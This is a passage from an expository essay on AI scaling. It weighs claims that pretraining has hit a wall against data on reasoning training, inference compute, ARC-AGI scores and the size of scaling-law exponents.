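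Marcus goes further in his 2025 article, declaring that pure scaling has failed. His main evidence is Grok 3, which Elon Musk said had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. It still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling, and it told Marcus with certainty about an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. Under the Chinchilla formula, however, 15 times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so a model should still make plenty of mistakes after such an increase. The errors do count against the people who promised that one more increase would make models reliable.

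If "pure scaling" means enlarging pretraining and changing nothing else, the laboratories' choices support Marcus, since all of them turned to other methods. He expected those methods to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, and to do little for open-ended problems. According to Williams, Alpöge and Claude announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This was a far larger advance than the "mild improvements" Marcus saw in early 2025, but it came in mathematics, where he had expected the new methods to help.

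The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more specific case in their mid-2024 essay "AI scaling myths". They argued that people had misread the research, since scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text but not which new abilities will appear. They also saw signs that developers were close to the limit of high-quality data and under strong commercial pressure to make models smaller. They put the chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence at virtually zero. Within months the laboratories were complaining about data, and GPT-5 was later an example of the pressure towards smaller models. The claim about general intelligence is harder to test, because no laboratory now relies on scaling alone.

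The most recent criticism comes from the November 2026 edition of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an assessment every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. The first conclusion listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and longer computation at the time of use. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel considers compute for frontier models too expensive and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

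This claim is about supply and cost, so it is consistent with OpenAI's falling losses on code, which Raschka wrote about 12 days later. A loss can keep falling while each further reduction becomes unaffordable. The panel also did not predict a slowdown in AI as a whole. It concluded at the end that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

### Telling a bottleneck from a floor

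Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, offers a way to think about what a "scaling wall" might be. The paper treats the task as a set of separate components, each of which adds a fixed amount to the loss until the model learns it. A given design and training method can learn some components eventually and others never:

loss = components out of reach + components within reach but not yet learned

The first part is a floor for that system, and the second shrinks as resources grow. Text that is unpredictable for any model would add a further floor. Measuring the loss at one scale gives only the sum of the two parts. In one of Wang's examples, six components add 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04 to the loss until a model learns them. A model that has learned the first, second and sixth has a loss of 0.41, and a model that has learned the first, third and fourth has a loss of 0.35. If the second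 model's design can never learn the 0.25 component, that model is already close to its floor, and the first model will overtake it despite having a higher loss now.

Several quite different causes can therefore flatten a curve for a while, and Wang proposes interventions to separate them:

- Train for longer. If the loss returns to its earlier slope, the obstacle was temporary.
- Change the network's design or training method and keep the data the same. If the slope or the lowest attainable loss improves, the limit probably lay in the old system.
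- Push several well-chosen but different systems over a long range of resources. If they all converge on the same loss, that loss is more likely to reflect noise in the data or a badly specified task.

Wang has not run these tests on language models, and at the scale of GPT-4.5 each would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The first test is also hard to interpret when text is scarce, because training longer then means repeating more of the text, which can flatten the curve by itself. The 2024 press reports described one unsatisfactory run per company, each with its own data and design, which does not amount to any of the three tests.

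The paper also conjectures that progress across generations looks like a staircase, in which a structural change brings new components within reach and scaling then works through them. OpenAI's measurements on code may be an example. They at least show that the company's later models got past whatever held Orion back, though outsiders cannot tell whether new data, new methods or more compute was responsible.

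### Larger runs in 2026

Epoch AI expected the pause in pretraining to be short. Reasoning training had cost so little that developers could multiply its budget tenfold every four months or so. At that rate, it would soon cost as much as pretraining, and the easy savings would end. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You was more cautious about the largest runs and did not expect one of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

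The laboratories have confirmed little since. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company had used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to train GPT-6, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a second-hand account on a Chinese games site. If each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and spends 40 percent of its time on useful work, three months of training would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be more than was used for Grok 4, and so almost certainly more than for GPT-4.5, but the length of the training and the share that was pretraining cannot be inferred from the number of chips.

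A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggested a still higher figure for two models of 2026, about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The estimate is based on electrical power. A 300-megawatt data centre can run about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second, and three months at 40 percent use comes to 1.3 × 10^27. This is the compute Anthropic could have used, and the company has not said how much it did use. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of. If the commenter is right, runs of 10^27 FLOP arrived about a year earlier than You expected.

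In a July 2026 memo to clients, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had overcome its problems with pretraining and was working on a much bigger model, code-named Doug. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the memo and the firm's view that OpenAI had built everything from o1 to the GPT-5 series on base models of the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has not confirmed that. If the firm is right, OpenAI went nearly two years without a successful new generation of base model for general use. That would make the 2024 reports of trouble more credible, but would also suggest that the trouble was temporary.

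Among the new models, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has the best-documented gain. *Reevaluating AI 2027*, another forum post, lists the longest tasks each model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The figure was 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and 186 minutes for Mythos Preview two months later. One estimate in the comments on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the increase at about eight months of progress at the usual rate. Believers in pretraining would hope for a gain of this size from a much larger model, but Anthropic also improved its reasoning training over the same period, and no published experiment separates the effects of model size and reasoning training.

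Text may become the tighter limit as training runs grow. A comment on *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the models of 2026, at around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, still had enough text, but that a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would need 4.5 times more than developers will have.

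## Reasoning training and longer thinking: how much compute a further gain takes

A laboratory that runs short of good text can still use more compute without making its model larger. It can give the model more reasoning training, or let the finished model do more work on each question, which takes more inference compute.

Reasoning training works by trial and error. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely, and those that score below it less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no attempt differs from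 the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, and these run out as the model improves.

A developer trains a model once but uses inference compute every time someone asks a question, whether for a longer chain of thought or for many attempts.

### The two graphs that launched o1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reasoning training, the other against the compute used to answer. Both compute axes were logarithmic, and in both graphs the points lay close to a straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version gave relative values, and each graph covered a factor of about 100. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning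 Scale?* (2025), reads these scores from them:

| Resource multiplied by 100 | Score at the start | Score at the end | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 33% | 66% | 16.5 |
| Inference compute | 20% | 80% | 30 |

Both slopes are steep compared with the GPT-2 models' gain on MATH of 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in size. The o1 results presumably come from the middle of an S-curve, where scores rise fastest and a straight line fits well.

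### ARC-AGI before and after o3

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the rules of earlier puzzles should not help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

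Larger base models improved little on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), gives scores of 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, even GPT-4.5, a vastly larger model than GPT-3, reached only about 10 percent, compared with over 95 percent for people. Chollet took this as clear evidence that more pretraining does not by itself produce flexible intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which he co-founded, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that base models can only recall and blend patterns from their training data. The latest base models still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026.

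Chollet's observation has held up, but a forecast based on it would have been wrong. If GPT-4.5 took about 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-3, the score rose by 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching 87.5 percent would take about 23 more tenfold increases. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 87.5 percent in December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5 came out.

It needed a great deal of inference compute to do so. Within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, o3 scored 75.7 percent. The higher score took 172 times as much compute, which at the same price would cost up to $1.7 million for the whole test. The extra compute added 5.3 points per tenfold increase, far fewer than the 30 that o1 had gained on AIME. A score of 75.7 percent leaves less room to rise, but o3's gain was also smaller in log-odds, which allow for that, at 0.36 per tenfold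 increase compared with 1.39 for o1. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that such gains typically level off as thinking time increases.

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, so longer thinking does not explain the whole jump. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet calling the result "a genuine breakthrough", but argues that o3 is not a general intelligence and questions how well ARC-AGI measures progress towards one.

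### The later ARC versions in 2026

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle and takes people about five minutes. The Decoder reports that o3 barely reached 1 to 2 percent. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. The basic score for a completed level is

(moves a person needs / moves the AI needs)^2

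An AI that takes twice as many moves as a person therefore gets 25 percent. At launch, the best of the four leading models tested scored 0.5 percent. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
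| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The last two models do well on the original puzzles and very badly on the games, so a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on another.

Practice probably explains part of the rise on the two older versions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers trained their reasoning models on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

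Changes to the software around a model greatly raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed what had gone before. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent by building an agent system around it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 with the standard software and 99.9 percent for $19,000 with a special "provider adapter". The higher score cost less, so extra thinking cannot explain the gain.

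Such gains do not always carry over to new problems. In the foundation's early tests, software that researchers had built around a few known games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation's 2026 competition provides stronger evidence of general progress because its entries are scored on private puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year, and that all the winning programs can run offline.

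### Ord's exchange rate

Ord uses the o1 graphs to compare how much inference compute and reasoning-training compute must increase to raise the AIME score from 20 to 80 percent. Inference compute must increase by a factor of 100. Reasoning training adds 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the 60-point gain takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much. Ord rounds the slope for training to half that for inference, which gives four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much.

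An S-curve through the same two scores also gives 4.0 orders of magnitude, so the choice of curve matters far less here than it did for MATH. Errors in reading the graph matter more. If each end of the training line could be off by 3 points, the gain could take anywhere from about 1,200 to 28,000 times as much compute.

A graph from the launch of o3 gives some support. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent as reasoning training grew 10,000-fold, an average of about 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

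At these rates, ten times the reasoning training raises scores about as much as three times the thinking, by about 15 points. OpenAI gave o3 ten times the reasoning training of o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two tests. But Ord infers from his rule that GPT-5 had ten times the reasoning training of o3, so this comparison isn't independent evidence for the rule.

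Reasoning training also lets a model use much longer chains of thought. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the ordinary model it was probably built on. The reasoning model was only slightly better when their answers were the same length. But it could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, which adds about 44 points at a rate of 30 points per tenfold increase in length. Users therefore get most of the benefit only if someone pays for the longer answers.

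### A model generation for a million times the training

Ord then estimates how much reasoning-training compute would have to grow to match a GPT generation, which is about a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. He cites two earlier estimates that matching such an increase takes roughly 1,000 times the inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. Reasoning training needs twice as many orders of magnitude, so he estimates a factor of 1,000,000.

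Ord calls this estimate an educated guess. It is much less certain than the figure of 10,000, because it multiplies two uncertain numbers and uses the product as an exponent. If reasoning training needed only 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, the factor would be about 32,000.

His argument about compute does not depend on the exact factor. Reasoning training started with so little compute that its early growth added almost nothing to the total. The table sets pretraining compute at 1.

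| Cost of reasoning training | Total training cost | Rise in total cost from ten times more reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times |

In late 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already increased reasoning training about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI had reached the third row of the table. He calculated that another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of that size, and using five years of the world's electricity. He thought a further 10- or 100-fold increase might bring another jump or two in reasoning, but that developers could not keep scaling up reasoning training at little cost after that.

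If compute grows fourfold each year, a millionfold increase takes ten years, and the 100-fold increase that once separated one GPT generation from the next takes 3.3 years. If his estimate is right, reasoning training alone would produce new generations about a third as fast as pretraining once did.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve if it thinks long enough. But it argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because the figure rests on a few data points from one company's early reasoning models. OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and better methods can steepen the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one recipe had more than twice the slope of another.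 Doubling the slope in the o1 graph would remove the gap, and a 100-fold increase in reasoning training would then be enough to go from 20 to 80 percent. Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than o1 or o3 did, so their results show that the slope can change but not what it is at the largest laboratories.

Ord also offers a theoretical reason for the poor returns. Reasoning training gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, because the model learns only whether a long answer was right. However, a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, not flatten it. A better explanation for a flatter curve is that solutions get longer as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten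 times as many rounds. That would halve the slope, and developers could steepen it by keeping solutions short.

Epoch AI points out that reasoning training lets models solve some tasks they previously could not solve however long they thought, including many of METR's long software tasks. The gain on these tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference compute, because no amount would have been enough without the training.

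The cost of thinking also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests. At that rate, 100 times as much thinking would cost the same in two to three years as the original amount does now.

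That helps only users who don't need the newest abilities as soon as they appear. Benchmarks may also overstate the savings, because small models that have learned from larger ones tend to score better than their general reliability would suggest. Ord's claim that progress increasingly depends on paying more per question therefore remains plausible for the hardest tasks, although the extra cost for any particular task should be temporary.

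### How far reasoning training could grow

Earlier in 2025, Epoch AI examined how long the compute used for reasoning training could keep growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3. Developers had disclosed little, so the analysis relied on estimates for a few other models.

| Model | Reasoning training, in FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
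| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1 × 10^23 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |

The Nvidia and Microsoft models were trained partly on other models' solutions, so they may have needed less reasoning training of their own. The R1 estimate is uncertain too. Khatri and colleagues put the figure at only 3.75 percent for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on reasoning training, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

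The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOP, 2.2 orders of magnitude above the estimate for R1's reasoning training. If reasoning training compute grew tenfold every four months, it would gain three orders of magnitude a year, while total training compute was gaining about 0.6, so it would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI expected this to happen perhaps within a year, after which reasoning training could grow only about as fast as total training compute, or fourfold a year. With Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, the yearly gain from scaling reasoning training would then fall from 45 points to 9.

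Reasoning training caught up with pretraining about as quickly as predicted. If the Grok 4 chart is accurate, xAI used as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining by July 2025. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to doing the same.

Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning might slow after that point, but the ARC results show little sign of this. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent between March and November 2026. However, developers were improving their base models, training methods and agent software at the same time, and they keep the compute figures that would help separate these causes secret. The prediction could therefore still be right about reasoning training itself, even though overall progress in reasoning did not slow.

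Epoch AI warned of possible limits besides compute. Suitable problems might run out, training on mathematics and code might not help much in fields where answers are harder to check, and the experiments needed to find a good training method could cost far more than the final run. If research costs stay high, reasoning training will reach its practical limit sooner than the size of the final run would suggest.

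### ScaleRL and its ceilings

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large systematic study of how scores grow with reasoning training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip). They described the results with an S-curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct, R0 is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on reasoning training. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

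| Compute relative to M | Share of the total gain when B is 1 | Share of the total gain when B is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% |

Well above M, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, just as reducible loss does in pretraining.

The researchers combined the best of the methods they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000, and the later scores closely followed the prediction. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000, and the scores again stayed close to the curve.

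These forecasts reached only 2 and 2.8 times the compute used in the fits. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which comes to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP if each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. That is a little below Epoch AI's estimate for R1 and several hundred times less than the largest training runs.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61 percent, with a margin of about 2 points between repeated runs. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small scale had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that chose its recipe from short runs could easily pick the wrong one.

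Model size also mattered. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reasoning-training compute, and Scout's ceiling was much higher. Pretraining a larger model can therefore make later reasoning training more productive, and a forecast based on reasoning training alone would not account for this effect.

Khatri and colleagues measured the curves mainly on problems held out from the training collection. Scores on a separate test, AIME 2024, also rose steadily in the largest runs. But in runs that used few problems per training step, scores on outside tests stopped rising early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A forecast that is accurate for problems like those in training may therefore be wrong for other kinds.

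### A straight line or an S-curve

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared this S-curve with a straight line on two reasoning-training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. Within the range of compute used for fitting, both explained more than 99 percent of the variation in scores on average. When training continued to nearly twice that compute, scores from the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while scores from the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

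The paper also derives both curves from a simplified model of training, in which the AI system gradually learns to choose strategies that work. Each curve is a good approximation over a limited range, so a close fit there cannot show which will hold beyond it. Suppose a score follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 60 percent, and a forecaster measures it from 15 to 45 percent as compute grows ninefold. A straight line between those end points stays within 0.6 points of the curve over that range.

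| Compute relative to the end of the fit | Score on the S-curve | Score on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 54% |
| 10 | 58% | 76% |
| 100 | 60% | 108% |

At double the compute, the two predictions differ by only 3 points, which ordinary noise can hide. But according to the line, nine times the compute is enough to reach a target of 75 percent, while according to the S-curve, no amount of compute is enough.

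*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also reports results that may help explain such a ceiling. Reasoning training often raised the share of problems a model solved on the first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In a sample of 240 questions, the mathematics-trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. It had become more likely to use strategies that usually worked, but it had probably lost rarer ones that some problems required.

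By contrast, reasoning training raised success on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent at the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. In the sample of questions, about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still have been able to produce these strategies on rare occasions, since 16 answers are too few to show everything it can do. The results therefore do not settle whether reasoning training creates new abilities or makes rare ones dependable, though either can be a large improvement for a user who gets one answer.

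### Longer problems

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how success changes as problems get longer. The study tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position. The problems ranged from 2 to 500 items in length.

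Apart from a minimum score that may reflect lucky guesses, success fell roughly exponentially with length:

chance of success ≈ e^(−n/s)

Here n is the number of items, and s is a scale that depends on the model. The pattern is the same as in a chain of steps that must all be right, so 1/s is roughly the error rate per item. For addition, s was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, which means the error rate fell from roughly 3.8 to 0.3 percent.

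In the addition task, s grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.69 (95 percent range 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters made s about 1.6 times as large. Handling lists ten times as long with the same success rate would take about 28 times as many parameters (range 15 to 77). Raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent on a list of fixed length requires s to be 6.6 times as large, which takes about 15 times as many parameters.

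The larger models did not generally reach correct answers in fewer tokens. Longer problems required longer answers, although less than proportionally. Finding an item in a list twice as long took 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens. A user with longer problems therefore needs a larger model, which costs more per token, and must also pay for more tokens.

Laber and colleagues think these results may show a limit to making models larger, because each added parameter extends the manageable problem length by less than the one before. But an exponent of 0.69 is high compared with those for loss, such as Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 for parameters. It implies that much longer problems need models tens of times larger, far less than the astronomical increases in the 2021 forecast for MATH.

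The exact exponent may not apply elsewhere. The five models came from two families of base models, so they differed in more than size. The researchers also stopped each answer after 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, which could have made success fall faster on long problems. A short computer program can solve all four tasks at any of these lengths, so a model that can write and run one would not need to grow with the length of the list.

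## Small exponents: the claim that halving the error takes a thousand times the resources

Coveney and Succi (2025), two specialists in computer simulation, think the exponents of the 2020 scaling laws are too small for scaling up to make language models reliable. In *The wall confronting large language models*, they treat a model's loss like the error of a numerical simulation and ask what resources it would take to reduce it. They use no benchmark and name no target size.

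### The comparison with simulation

A simulation of heat flowing along a rod might calculate the temperature at N evenly spaced points. The result differs slightly from the exact solution, by an error that shrinks as 1/N^p, where p depends on the method. With the common value of p = 2, ten times as many points cut the error by a factor of 100. In d dimensions the points have to fill a volume, and the error falls only as the total number of points to the power of −p/d. Scientists therefore use Monte Carlo methods for problems with many dimensions. These methods estimate a result from random samples, and their exponent is 1/2 in any number of dimensions, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes 100 times as many samples, which researchers already consider a lot of computation.

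Kaplan and colleagues' exponents for loss were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for text and 0.050 for compute. Coveney and Succi generously round them up to 0.1 and apply the same arithmetic:

growth in resources needed = (reduction in error)^(1/exponent)

With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the loss tenfold takes 10^10 times the resources, and halving it takes 2^10, or 1,024, times. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) later used the figure for halving. With the compute exponent of 0.05, a tenfold reduction takes 10^20 times the compute, and halving takes 2^20, or about a million, times.

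Coveney and Succi acknowledge that language models do something no grid method could. A text of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where a grid method with p = 2 would have an exponent of 0.002. They object to the resources each improvement requires, which in their view make scientific reliability "intractable by any reasonable measure". They do not predict that scaling will stop working, and they accept that nobody has seen a wall, which in their terms would be a negative exponent, with more resources making the error larger.

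Toby Ord had done similar arithmetic six months earlier in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. On the 2020 graph, the loss does fall from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold, so this was more than an extrapolation. In Ord's view, better training methods had reduced the compute needed at every level of accuracy by the same factor, without changing the exponent.

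Ord's conclusion was milder: he called the scaling poor but predictable, and thought it could still be a good investment. Training runs were once so cheap that developers could afford to make them thousands of times larger, and a model's value might rise much faster than its accuracy. Increasing compute by a factor of 1,024 also need not take long. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes five years, and a factor of a million takes ten.

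### Halving the part that can fall

A model that predicts the tosses of a fair coin by giving heads and tails equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. No amount of computing power will halve that loss, because the model's probabilities are already correct. Text is also partly unpredictable, so a simulation's error should be compared with a language model's reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

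By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. Halving the total is impossible because the result, 0.97, would be below that floor. The graph in which Coveney and Succi compare language models with Monte Carlo methods has the same problem, since its loss falls from 1 at 10^14 parameters to 0.1 at 10^24. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to fail by about 10^12 parameters and a loss of 1.7, so the whole graph lies beyond that point.

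Under the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss can be halved with about 91 times the compute. The part of the loss due to finite model size falls as N^−0.34, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7 times the parameters. The part due to limited training text falls as D^−0.28, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.28), or 12 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two factors multiply.

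*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that these constants hardly change under three different ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues changes the answer to 49 times the compute. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents for parameters and text are both exactly one third, which gives 64 times.

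| Exponents used | What is halved | Parameters | Text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss | 9,100 times | 1,500 times | 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible loss | 7.7 times | 12 times | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible loss | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |
| Liu and Gore | reducible loss | 8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The figures for parameters and text in the first row each apply when the other resource is plentiful. In the other rows, both resources have to grow together.

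The choice of target therefore changes the compute required by a factor of more than 10,000. A million times Chinchilla's compute would lower its total loss by only 11 percent but remove 88 percent of its reducible loss. Returns still diminish, since each further halving of the reducible loss requires 49 to 91 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, each halving takes about three years.

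### The reply about the pedestal

Succi and colleagues answered this objection in June 2026, in particular as it appears in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), an earlier paper by Liu, Gore and a colleague. They call the floor a "pedestal" and argue that it does not rescue scaling. Their argument uses a running exponent, the slope of the total loss at a given scale:

running exponent = exponent of the reducible loss × (reducible loss / total loss)

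As a model grows, the reducible loss becomes a smaller share of the total, and the running exponent shrinks. For an exponent of 1/3 to remain visible after a millionfold increase in size, the irreducible loss would have to be under about 1 percent of the starting loss, and real values are far higher. Succi and colleagues conclude that the small exponents are the ones that matter for large models.

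The arithmetic is right, and for Chinchilla the result is even more extreme than claimed. The formula's compute exponent for the reducible loss is about 0.154, and about 13 percent of Chinchilla's loss is reducible, so its running exponent is 0.02, less than half the 2020 figure. But a running exponent goes to zero for any model that approaches a floor, however quickly it does so, so a tiny one can mean either that progress is very slow or that the model is almost perfect. For example, a method that halved its reducible loss with every doubling of compute would have a running exponent of only 0.01 once it came within 0.017 of a floor of 1.69.

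Succi and colleagues also argue that a sound numerical method must converge on the exact answer as resources grow, and that a field that drops this requirement is hardly scientific. In text prediction, however, the exact answer is the true probability of each possible next token, and a model whose loss reached the floor would output those probabilities.

The floor may also help explain why the 2020 exponents were so low. When only a third of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.154 looks like 0.05. According to the Chinchilla formula, that happens at around 2 × 10^20 FLOP, within the range of the 2020 experiments. The floor cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 line stayed straight down to tiny models, where a curve with a floor should have been steeper. Liu and Gore suggest that a different, shallower law applies early in training, before a model's predictions become confident.

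### The dimension of the data

To explain why the exponents are small, Succi and colleagues turn to a theory from Sharma and Kaplan (2020), *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Data with thousands of measured features may vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of those ways is its intrinsic dimension, d. Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional space into N cells of width s and fits a straight-line approximation in each. Filling the space takes 1/s^d cells. The approximation is off by an amount proportional to s^2, and the loss grows with the square of that, s^4. Replacing s with N gives

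reducible loss proportional to 1/N^(4/d)

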